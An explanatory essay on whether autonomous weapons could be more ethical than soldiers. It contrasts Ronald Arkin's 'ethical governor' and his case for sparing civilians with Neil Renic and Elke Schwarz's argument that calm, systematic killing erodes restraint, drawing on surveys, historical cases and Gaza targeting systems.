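# Neil Renic and the claim that autonomous weapons could be more ethical than soldiers

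## The case that autonomous weapons could spare civilians

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such weapons could one day fight more ethically than soldiers do, and above all whether they could kill fewer civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks they could, and his laboratory built software meant to show how. Neil Renic disagrees. He is a lecturer in ethics at UNSW Canberra, a fellow of the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to UNSW's *Dr Neil Renic*. In reply to Arkin and others who make similar cases, he and his co-author Elke Schwarz argue that calm, systematic killing can be worse than killing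 in anger.

### Definitions and current use

Much of the debate relies on a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, after activation, can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) explains how they work. Sensors register heat, shape, movement, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes if these readings match a generalized "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore cannot know beforehand exactly who or what it will hit.

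A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do the rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The definition excludes drones that only steer themselves and decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets for a human to approve or reject.

Writers on the subject also sort weapons by the operator's place in the decision "loop". A weapon with a human *in* the loop attacks only what a person has approved, so it falls outside the ICRC's definition. A weapon with a human *on* the loop attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. If the human is *out* of the loop, nobody can step in.

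International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all autonomous weapons. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Its rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. A lawful attack may therefore kill civilians, and there is no agreed formula for judging how much harm is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that human commanders and combatants must make such judgements and answer for them, whatever technical tasks a machine performs.

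Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with a supervisor able to intervene. Drones that choose which people or vehicles to strike are newer. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armies have deployed them in some conflict zones, though not widely. No treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to work on possible rules for two more years. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

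### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin's standard for autonomous weapons is the conduct of actual soldiers, which he considers poor, not perfection. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he assumes that wars will continue and that troops under the strain of combat will go on breaking the law. He argues that if a robot could respect IHL better than those troops and carry out the mission just as well, fewer civilians would die. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he adds that armies might then have a moral duty to use such robots. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which wants autonomous weapons banned, had itself described the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative.

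Arkin's first reason for thinking a robot could do better than a soldier is that it has no life to protect. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A commander can order a machine to wait or move closer, and can accept its loss. Arkin also expects that robots will eventually carry sensors better suited to the battlefield than human eyes and ears, including radar that penetrates walls and instruments that detect sound and ground vibration.

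The third reason, which has drawn the most attention, is that engineers can build a robot without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. It will not panic or take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that fear and hysteria are "always latent in combat" and push soldiers towards crime.

Arkin's fourth reason is that robots "need not" be vulnerable to what psychologists call "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, although it was climbing along a civilian route. Arkin's claim is about what designers could achieve, and he offers no test of it.

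Fifth, before firing, computers can combine information from many distant sources, including human intelligence, far faster than a person can. Sixth, a robot teamed with soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations. Arkin thinks its presence alone might make the soldiers behave better.

Not all of these advantages depend on autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger and can use the same sensors, and an unarmed camera can record a crime. The case for taking the human out of the decision to attack therefore rests chiefly on the machine's speed and its lack of emotion and biased perception. On remote pilots, Arkin replies that abuses occur even when an operator directly controls a Predator or Reaper drone. He borrows the phrase "numbed killing" for killing from so far away that people can pretend their victims are not human, and takes this danger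 as a further reason to build restraint into the weapon. In doing so, he also admits that soldiers can do wrong without rage or fear, which is Renic and Schwarz's starting point.

### The 2006 survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin relies on a US Army report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), for evidence that soldiers set a low standard. A team of behavioural health professionals questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. It was the fourth such survey in the Iraq war and the first with questions about battlefield ethics.

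About 10% of the soldiers and marines reported that they had mistreated noncombatants. Well over a third thought that torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to obtain important information about insurgents, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. On several questions the two services differed:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
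| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which fits Arkin's third reason well. But heavy combat and mental health problems were associated with a similar increase. Troops who have seen heavy fighting are often angry and mentally unwell too, so the comparison does not show that anger was the cause.

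The survey also measured milder conduct than the atrocities in Arkin's argument. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, writes that the report defined mistreatment as stealing from a noncombatant, needlessly damaging or destroying property, or hitting or kicking someone. The troops described their own attitudes and conduct, and people tend to understate their own misconduct, so the true rate may have been higher. The team did not count killings, so the figures don't show how many civilians died because a soldier was angry or afraid.

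Arkin also cites an older sociological study of Vietnam that deals more directly with killing. It found that all of the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so they don't give a rate of killing either.

The Army drew a different lesson from its report. Major General Gale Pollock, then acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited good leadership. Her claim that they had not acted is hard to reconcile with the tenth who reported mistreating people. The answers give some support to her point about leadership, since a third of the marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must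 not mistreat noncombatants. Clearer orders are a cheaper remedy than robots, but Arkin doubts that orders and training will ever be enough, because he believes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain".

### How the ethical governor works

Low human standards help Arkin's case only if engineers can build a machine that exceeds them. His laboratory's main contribution is software called the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe speeds. It sits between the part of the robot that decides what to do and the parts that move and shoot. If the proposed action is lethal and outside the set of permissible actions, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the robot does not fire.

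1. The robot's perception system puts a possible target in a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. The software turns what it has about the scene into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.
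3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Those drawn from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. Those drawn from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may shoot, sit in a short-term memory for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation. Unless at least one active rule of engagement calls for force against this target, the robot holds its fire. An attack that breaks no rule is still not enough.
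5. The last check is for proportionality. Starting with the most effective weapon, the software searches through the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm to bystanders and buildings. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon passes, there is no attack.

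For the final comparison, the designers used a table with five levels of military necessity. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 justifies low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint failed so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

The laboratory tested the prototype in a simulator, on an imaginary drone armed with missiles and bombs. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor stopped the strike because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property, not because of the funeral. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a bomb release point that would spare both buildings, and allowed the attack although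 the people in the taxi might die.

These runs show that software can apply written rules to a scene that someone has already described correctly. They did not test the harder part, which is telling combatants from civilians with a sound estimate of uncertainty. The design assumes the robot can already do this, and the weapon data and the damage table were hypothetical. Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and lists the recognition of legitimate targets, and of people who are wounded or have surrendered, among the profound problems still to solve.

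A second limit is that the machine can be no more restrained than the people who configure it, and better sensors would not change this. These people write the constraints, set the threshold and decide how important a target is. A governor set at level 5 would permit strikes that the same governor would block at level 2, even if the software worked correctly. Arkin accepts that humans remain responsible, since the machine has no moral agency.

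### Arkin's conditions

Arkin would not give such weapons to an army today. Arkin (2015) limits them to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone. There, he argues, a machine needs only "bounded morality", which means meeting moral standards only in the situations its engineers designed it for. He wants the weapons to work alongside soldiers and never replace them. He also wants a human to be able to override them while they run, but this is in tension with his fifth reason, because if battle moves too fast for people to make sound decisions, a supervisor will often act too late.

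He also restricts them to high-intensity wars between states and excludes counterinsurgency, so that they will seldom encounter civilians. This is prudent, but it somewhat weakens his argument. His survey came from Iraq, where American troops were fighting insurgents among the population, so it documents misconduct in the kind of war he excludes. There should be fewer civilians nearby to save in the wars where he would allow the robots.

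Arkin favours a moratorium over a ban, with research continuing but no deployment until the weapons meet the standard. He cites two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argued in 2013 that a ban would not work and that the existing laws of war could, and Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson, who proposed regulation instead. He also quotes a *Newsweek* article by Ronald Bailey, who warned that a pre-emptive ban could turn out to be "a tragic moral failure" if the weapons proved more discriminating than people. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has since defended autonomous weapons too.

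Arkin (2020) repeats in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* that nobody should use autonomous weapons in war until they have demonstrated humanitarian benefits. They must, he says, spare noncombatants better than soldiers do. If the technology cannot reduce collateral damage, he writes, "then indeed it should be banned".

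## Renic's argument about calm and systematic killing

Much of Arkin's case rests on machines lacking the emotions that push soldiers into crime. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, accept that people driven by rage, fear and hatred have murdered the innocent for as long as there have been wars. They also accept that combatants learn the rules too slowly and discard them too quickly. But they object that this account of wartime crime leaves out what the philosopher Jonathan Glover called "cold violence", killing driven by calculation instead of anger or hatred.

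They also concede that armies need systems. Military organisation and the laws of war both replace individual judgement with fixed rules, often for the better. They oppose "intensified systematization", their term for violence in which calculation, classification and optimization come before everything else. Their examples include colonial wars, Nazi camps, the American use of body counts in Vietnam and the drone strikes of the War on Terror, though they deny that autonomous weapons are morally close to genocide.

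Their argument has four steps:

1. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic, so the absence of rage does not guarantee restraint.
2. Intensified systematization weakens restraint in two ways. It lowers the moral status of the people who are killed as members of a category (target degradation), and it wears away the judgement and responsibility of the people who kill as parts of a system (agent degradation).
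3. Killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic in this sense, because the weapon can act only on categories and calculations.
4. Autonomous weapons therefore endanger restraint even if they put an end to crimes of passion, and they risk more of what the article calls "the cold, dispassionate misconduct of human systems".

Arkin could accept the first step, since he himself worries about "numbed killing". But if the weapons removed hot violence and left cold violence as it was, fewer civilians would die. To refute Arkin on his own terms, Renic and Schwarz have to show that the weapons would add enough cold violence to cancel that gain.

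### Killing by category

The case for target degradation begins with how a weapon recognises a person. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Engineers train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on many images that people have labelled, for instance as "enemy". The network learns which features help distinguish the labels. For a new image, it produces a label and a confidence percentage, which the weapon checks against a threshold, as Arkin's governor does. A system may also use data about a person's behaviour and surroundings to infer whether he fits a normal or a threatening pattern.

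Renic and Schwarz argue that because the system's classification is always an approximation, a person can die for resembling a category, whatever he has done or intends to do. They add that he cannot find out how the system classed him or object to it. Renic had already written about drones and the dehumanisation of violence in a 2018 article listed in UNSW's *Select Publications*. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, he said he was worried about the category "military-age male", which he said had already caused a great deal of unjust harm and which programmers might now hard-code into a weapon. According to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*, he also allowed that some uses are less troubling, such as a weapon at sea, away from civilians, that looks for uniformed enemies on the deck of a ship.

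That concession matters for the third step of the argument, because classification is just as mechanical at sea as in a city. If the sea case is less troubling, much of the harm must come from categories that fit badly and not from classification itself. The laws of war also let soldiers kill by category, since they may shoot an enemy in uniform even if he is a reluctant conscript who has never fired a shot. Renic and Schwarz grant that armies have always sorted enemies by signs such as uniforms, but they reply that many of today's enemies don't wear uniforms, so armies rely instead on data and weaker inferences.

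Renic and Schwarz also argue that an autonomous weapon cannot weigh everything that makes a person "morally liable" to attack. This is a stricter standard than the law sets for soldiers. Their point is stronger in borderline cases, where a soldier might notice that a man is wounded or trying to surrender. Arkin lists these cases among his unsolved problems.

### Kelman's three processes

To explain agent degradation, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who wrote about massacres in 1973. Kelman identified three conditions that weaken people's ordinary inhibitions against violence: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. He thought that hostility towards the victims, often racial, played a part in mass killing but was not its main cause.

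Authorization happens when a legitimate authority orders, encourages or quietly permits violence, and people take part "without really making a decision". For Renic and Schwarz, a weapon's authority comes from seeming neutral and better at calculation than its users, rather than from giving orders. An operator who has seconds to respond, and who rarely understands how the system reached its result, can do little except trust it. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily automation bias. In the 2026 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu describes how this trust might grow. He expects that after a run of successful missions, soldiers will treat the machine's solutions like orders from a seasoned veteran and stop feeling responsible for them.

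Experiments do not always find such deference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a phone or camera, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the cadets' choices, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes. But the cadets could see the stranger for themselves, and the labels only named objects. Someone supervising a swarm of drones would have far less information to check the machine's output against.

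Reports from Gaza suggest the opposite. The journalist Yuval Abraham wrote that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked for bombing, just to check that the target was male. One of his sources called the humans a "rubber stamp". Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) makes the general point that human approval can shrink to a "nominal input".

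Lavender is a decision-support system, though, so it doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Kelman's idea fits such systems well because an operator can defer to them. It fits a supervised weapon less well, and a weapon that attacks unsupervised least of all. With an unsupervised weapon, the person who might fail to think is the commander who activates it, and neither the cadets nor the reports on Lavender show how carefully commanders would make that decision.

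Routinization divides the work so that nobody has to face the moral question, and each person attends to the details of a task instead of its meaning. With an autonomous weapon, some people design the system, others write its algorithms or set its parameters, a commander deploys it, and an operator may watch it run. Each can do the job properly without asking whether a particular person should die. Renic and Schwarz value moments of doubt highly because they give someone a chance to intervene when the rules permit killing people who should be spared.

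Arkin's governor partly addresses this worry. People must configure it in advance, so they have to make some moral decisions that a frightened rifleman would never make. But those decisions are about kinds of target, and nobody has to consider the individual person afterwards.

Güneysu sees a slower danger, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. If soldiers learn restraint by practising it, those who leave decisions to machines will gradually lose the ability to make them. He reports that critics find this speculative, or think soldiers will simply be "differently skilled". He replies that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, including nursing. His military evidence is the conduct of Israeli soldiers in Gaza, though he admits that further research must establish how much of the dehumanization there came from AI.

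Kelman's third process, dehumanization, strips victims of their standing as individuals, so that moral rules no longer seem to protect them. Kelman thought it also damaged the perpetrator, who stops acting on his own values and becomes "alienated within his task". According to Renic and Schwarz, autonomous weapons separate thought from feeling, leaving no room for the empathy that might have made someone relent. This reverses Arkin's point about emotion, since a machine that cannot want revenge also cannot feel pity. Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, adds that people who use such weapons will feel they have allowed a death instead of causing it, which further weakens their inhibitions.

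Renic and Schwarz complicate this account in a footnote to *Crimes of Dispassion*. They write that dehumanization in the American drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts describe the intimacy and psychological strain of the strikes. Distance alone evidently did not numb everyone. But drone crews watch the people they kill, while the user of an autonomous weapon might never see its victims.

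Renic's other work rules out agent degradation as an excuse for people who acted as parts of a system. Pelopidas and Renic (2024) criticise politicians and the media for presenting foreseeable, solvable harms from drones as tragic dilemmas, and accountable people as powerless observers. This criticism is compatible with Renic's argument about agent degradation if a system can make it harder for people to exercise judgement without removing their duty to do so.

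### Is the victim any less dead?

Renic and Schwarz argue that the wrong in a machine's strike lies in how the target is chosen. In their view, people deserve not to be hunted by systems that "lack the capacity to properly assess and weigh their moral worth". This is their answer to an obvious objection to appeals to dignity, which is that it is hard to see how a machine's strike could be morally worse than a drone pilot's when the missile burns and tears a body in the same way. They admit that armies led by humans constantly fail to treat people as they should, but they object that machines, unlike humans, are not even able to do so.

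This is a deontological argument, under which the act is wrong whatever its results. It would count against an autonomous weapon even if the weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers do. Arkin could fairly ask why the civilians it would have spared should die so that a human can make the choice, and the reply about process does not answer that question. The argument also risks condemning older weapons. An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the individuals there, and it may be that nobody in the chain of command has weighed their worth individually.

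### Is the weapon only a tool?

The other objection comes from Deane Baker, a military ethicist who co-authored the paper on the cadet experiment. In his 2022 book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, he argues that an autonomous weapon reflects the intent of the people who decide to use it, and that they, not the machine, make the decision to kill. Heller takes a similar view. If Baker and Heller are right, it makes little sense to blame the weapon for cold violence, since it is as good or bad as its users.

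Renic and Schwarz call these observations "true but incomplete". They quote the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who argues that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control have delegated the legal and ethical judgements to it. They add that engineers train such systems instead of just programming them, so much of the calculation happens without supervision. Frequent updates make the systems hard to verify, and the systems improve by making errors, which in war means lost lives. Schwarz and Renic (2025) returned to the dispute in their reply to Heller.

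The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Baker is right that a person decides to use the weapon and remains answerable for it, but Chengeta is also right that this person may never have judged whether the particular man it kills was a lawful target. The same is true of a landmine, which involves no training. Training adds another difficulty, because there may be no written rule that anyone could have read and approved beforehand.

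How much follows from this is debatable. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in *Ethics and Armed Forces*, accepts that unreliability or unpredictability should affect how, when and where armies use these weapons, but denies that it supports any blanket conclusion about them. This is close to Arkin's position and to what Renic said about ships.

### How much civilian harm comes from emotion?

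A calm machine could save many people if fear and rage cause most civilian deaths, even if it also encouraged some cold violence, but its calm would save few if most deaths come from policy, error and accepted collateral damage. Dawes, who directs a human rights programme at Macalester College, takes the second view in his paper for Article 36, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons. He writes that the great majority of civilian death, injury and deprivation comes from accumulated collateral damage, mistakes and harms that institutions have come to treat as normal. If he is right, Arkin's case is much weaker, but Dawes gives no figures or source for the claim.

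His claim about atrocities is better supported. Decades of research after the Holocaust found that perpetrators had much the same personalities as millions of people who never hurt anyone, and Dawes concludes that atrocities generally come from systems. The finding that perpetrators are ordinary is good evidence against blaming war crimes on sadists, but not against Arkin's view, which blames the strain that combat puts on ordinary people.

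In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which attributes close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan to misidentification. This supports Dawes on the importance of mistakes. It also supports Arkin's argument, since his robot is supposed to have better sensors and be able to wait for a second look. The figure doesn't separate error from emotion, because a frightened soldier is more likely to mistake a farmer for a fighter.

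Elliott, Renic and Wolfendale argue in *Dirty hands, savage enemies, and bad apples* (2025) that most war crimes happen in war's "colder" moments, such as after a firefight, in a detention facility or in an air operations centre far from the fighting. They give no count to support this, but their Australian case shows how institutions can be involved. An official inquiry initially counted 39 murders by Australian special forces in Afghanistan, and more than 200 special forces soldiers knew of such crimes and failed to report them.

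Soldiers who kill calmly do not always have calculated motives, though. An Australian court found that Ben Roberts-Smith, a decorated corporal, had pressured a new soldier to execute an elderly man as an initiation, and had murdered another prisoner before drinking beer from the dead man's prosthetic leg. Neither panic nor calculation explains these acts well. A robot would not have committed them, which supports Arkin's argument, although his emphasis on fear and rage somewhat obscures this.

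Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes supports Renic's argument more strongly. It includes pressure to produce a high body count and the belief that atrocities are strategically useful, and calm officials can act on either. Renic warns in *The Cost of Atrocity* that such misconduct can prevent a state from achieving its political goals, but leaders who believe otherwise may still order it.

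Governments, like soldiers, can act on emotion. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) grants that revenge, fear and frustration have driven states to go to war recklessly. He allows that AI might temper such impulses, but worries that it will also encourage "action bias", the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing, and leave operators morally inert. A government that went to war in fury, using weapons that feel no emotion, would combine the two kinds of violence that *Crimes of Dispassion* distinguishes.

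The claim that machines would increase cold violence rests mainly on speed and scale. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) apply Kelman's three processes to the Gospel, another Israeli decision-support system, which produced targets in Gaza far faster than was previously possible. They conclude that such systems serve to expand the list of targets, not to refine it. They also write that Israel's military had explicitly rejected a more restrictive approach to targeting. The software made it easier to carry out this less restrictive policy on a large scale, but it is impossible to tell from this case how many of the deaths would have happened without the software.

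## Whether the historical comparisons hold

For most of their evidence that calm, systematic violence wears restraint away, Renic and Schwarz look further back than Gaza, to four historical cases.

### The four cases

In the last phase of the Second Boer War (1899–1902), British troops under Herbert Kitchener swept the South African countryside for guerrillas. Renic and Schwarz quote Thomas Pakenham's history of the war, which likens these drives to a "sporting shoot" with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The troops also cleared away everything that could sustain the guerrillas, "including women and children". Renic and Schwarz use the case to show the danger of a fixed category. Once the army treated the whole population as its target, a farmer's wife could not avoid being targeted by showing that she had done nothing.

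The Nazi camps were an extreme case of classification, in which people were treated only as members of a category. Each prisoner wore a coloured triangle showing their category, such as political prisoner, Jehovah's Witness, homosexual, criminal or Jew. The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that under the SS, bestial cruelty gave way to an "absolutely cold and systematic destruction of human bodies".

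In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, a Ford executive who became secretary of defense, tried to run the war by numbers and measured success mainly by the body count. Officials reasoned that killing enough of the enemy would bring victory, so troops came under pressure to kill as many suspected enemies as they could. According to the historian Nick Turse, they treated anyone in a conical hat or loose "black pajamas" as a potential adversary. Wayne Smith, an American medic, called the result "a real incentivizing of death". Nobody ever fully counted the innocent dead, and estimates of violent deaths among Vietnamese fighters and civilians together range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million.

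Renic and Schwarz use the American drone programme to examine the people who do the killing. Officials first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists "at the highest level". Standards slipped as the strikes became routine, until the programme was killing what the journalist Ryan Devereaux called "a never-ending stream of nobodies". An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and thought of him as a "selector". Barack Obama said in 2020 that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had had to impose reforms.

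Renic and Schwarz reject any moral equivalence with genocide. They describe systematic violence as a spectrum from the routine and unproblematic to the genocidal, and say that the extreme cases make its dangers easier to recognise. They find only an "echo" of the past in autonomous weapons, meaning conditions that might make wrongdoing easier.

These limits make the argument easier to defend, but they also weaken it. The Holocaust can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strongly it works at the milder end of the spectrum, where Renic and Schwarz place autonomous weapons. Vietnam and the drone strikes are better comparisons, because the United States was at least officially fighting within the laws of war. Since restraint broke down in all four cases, they show that this can happen under such systems but not how often it does.

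### Human conscience

People ran every one of these systems. They drove families off their farms, guarded the camps and reported the body counts, and too few refused. A defender of autonomous weapons could therefore cite the same history as evidence against human restraint. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2025) does not discuss the four cases, but they fit Heller's view that humans are "precisely the cause of war's barbarity". His 2023 article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, which began the exchange, also recounts what drone operators have said about their work. One told the writer Peter Singer that it was "like a video game". Another compared killing people to squashing an ant and said he was ready for some pizza afterwards.

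Renic and Schwarz can accept all of this, since on their account the system had weakened those consciences. They claim only that a person can recognise when he should stop, not that humans are a reliable safeguard. Some people do stop. In 1968, while American soldiers were murdering hundreds of villagers at My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors and had them flown to safety.

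A machine would not have begun that massacre on its own initiative, but it would not have done what Thompson did either. A machine that works properly does what people have configured it to do. Its obedience is an advantage when crimes come from soldiers who exceed their orders, as with the murders by Australian special forces, and a danger when they come from above. Much of the wrong in the four cases came from above, so they are a fair warning about what bad governments could do with obedient weapons.

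The drone programme supports a narrower conclusion than Renic and Schwarz draw from it. By Obama's account, the correction came from the president, not from an operator who balked at a strike. A president or minister could still make such a correction if the army used autonomous weapons. This is a reason for politicians to supervise the whole programme, but only a weak reason to have a person approve each attack.

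### Policy, hatred and method

One could also object that the crimes in these comparisons resulted from the policies, not the methods used to carry them out. Kitchener's army meant to clear the country of civilians, and the Nazi state meant to murder Jews. Neither chose its victims because it kept systematic records. A weapon designed to find lawful targets would have a different purpose, however methodically it worked.

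This objection seems right for the Boer War and the camps, because the decision about whom to harm came first. Vietnam is harder to explain this way. The body count rewarded killing regardless of who was killed, which made it useful to kill farmers even though no official policy targeted them. In the drone programme, the ease of striking also seems to have lowered the standard for choosing targets. In both cases the method changed the policy, which is what Renic and Schwarz fear will happen with autonomous weapons.

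Vietnam also has a fairly direct lesson for engineers. Software that optimises needs a measure of success, and if that measure is the number of targets struck, the software will favour striking more. But engineers can choose a different measure. Arkin's governor, for example, minimises harm to bystanders.

Another difficulty is that none of the cases was purely dispassionate. A "sporting shoot" is something people enjoy, and most victims of the Holocaust were chosen out of antisemitism. Even Kelman, on whom Renic and Schwarz rely, accepted that such hostility played a part. A machine cannot hate, and if hatred caused much of the killing, removing it would have saved many people.

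The best reply is that the hatred need not be in the person or machine that does the killing. A few officials who despise a group can define it as a target, and thousands of indifferent clerks and soldiers can then act on that definition. An autonomous weapon could take the place of the clerks and soldiers. The warning still holds on this account, but the machine would amplify the officials' hatred, so hot and cold violence are less distinct than *Crimes of Dispassion* suggests.

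### Systems that prevent killing

Armies also have systems meant to limit killing, such as rules of engagement, legal reviews and lists of protected sites. Renic and Schwarz grant that fixed rules often help, yet none of their four cases shows a system restraining violence.

The Pentagon's action plan for reducing civilian harm is a recent example of bureaucracy meant to keep civilians alive. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* describes a plan with almost a dozen objectives, each with its own phased plans. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since starved the programme of resources, while American forces have killed and wounded thousands of civilians.

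Renic and Schwarz could answer that they object only to *intensified* systematization, so a system built for restraint is not a counterexample. But then we cannot use the historical cases to determine which kind of system an autonomous weapon would be, and Arkin built his governor for restraint.

Whether the historical comparisons hold depends partly on why armies want autonomous weapons. Renic and Schwarz quote General John Murray, who asked an audience at a military academy in 2021 whether a human could choose which robots in a swarm to engage and make 100 individual decisions, then asked whether it was even necessary to have a human in the loop. His questions suggest that speed is a large part of the attraction, and a commander who buys a weapon for its speed has a reason to loosen any check that slows it down.

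### Heller's torpedoes and mines

Heller has precedents of his own, and they are much less alarming. He uses them against the ICRC's argument that the user of an autonomous weapon, not knowing exactly what it will hit, does not apply his intent to each attack. Heller replies that the same is true of weapons and tactics that armed forces have used for decades without ethical objection:

- The Mark 46 is a NATO-standard torpedo that has been in service since the early 1960s and homes in on sound. A helicopter crew fires it after a sonar contact, and it seeks out any submarine within range, not one particular submarine.
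- The CAPTOR was a deep-water mine of the Cold War. It distinguished friendly from enemy acoustic signatures and automatically fired its torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range of its sonar.
- In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding, to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. Heller adds barrage fire, in which they fill an area with fire without aiming at a given target.

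Baker similarly argues that if this degree of generality is acceptable for artillery and homing torpedoes, it is puzzling to condemn autonomous weapons for it.

In their reply, Schwarz and Renic deny that the torpedo and the mine are comparable to the weapons that worry them, which would use artificial intelligence to identify targets by a much broader set of parameters and would act with much more autonomy. This is a good but limited answer. Submarines are nearly always warships, so a weapon that attacks any enemy submarine will seldom hit a civilian, whereas in a city many innocent people resemble fighters. But the difference is one of degree, and it counts against only some uses of autonomous weapons, much like Renic's own concession about weapons at sea.

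Reconnaissance by fire is the harder precedent for Schwarz and Renic, because its victims can be anyone. They reply that the soldier who shoots still understands what a human being is and what it means to kill one, even if he does not know who is there. That understanding does not help a family hit by the first burst, though it may help the people next door if he hears screaming instead of return fire and stops. But a machine that examined the house before shooting might have spared the family too. The tactic's long use also does not make it right, and someone who thinks it wrong to shoot at whoever happens to be there can condemn both the soldier and the machine.

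Much the same is true of artillery and long-range missiles, whose users also don't see their victims. But a person does choose what a cruise missile will hit, and how much protection that gives depends on how carefully they choose.

### Project Maven and the school at Minab

Decision-support systems allow a partial test of these fears. They can show whether people defer to software and whether approval becomes routine, but they can't directly show what a weapon would do if nobody had to approve its targets.

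Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began using computer vision to find enemy personnel and vehicles in images and video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is a targeting platform from the company Palantir. Schwarz and Renic cite a 2024 report in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that users could authorise up to 80 targets in an hour, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" That leaves 45 seconds for each target. This process resembles the routine that Kelman described, but a quick final approval is not necessarily careless, since other people may have spent days checking the target.

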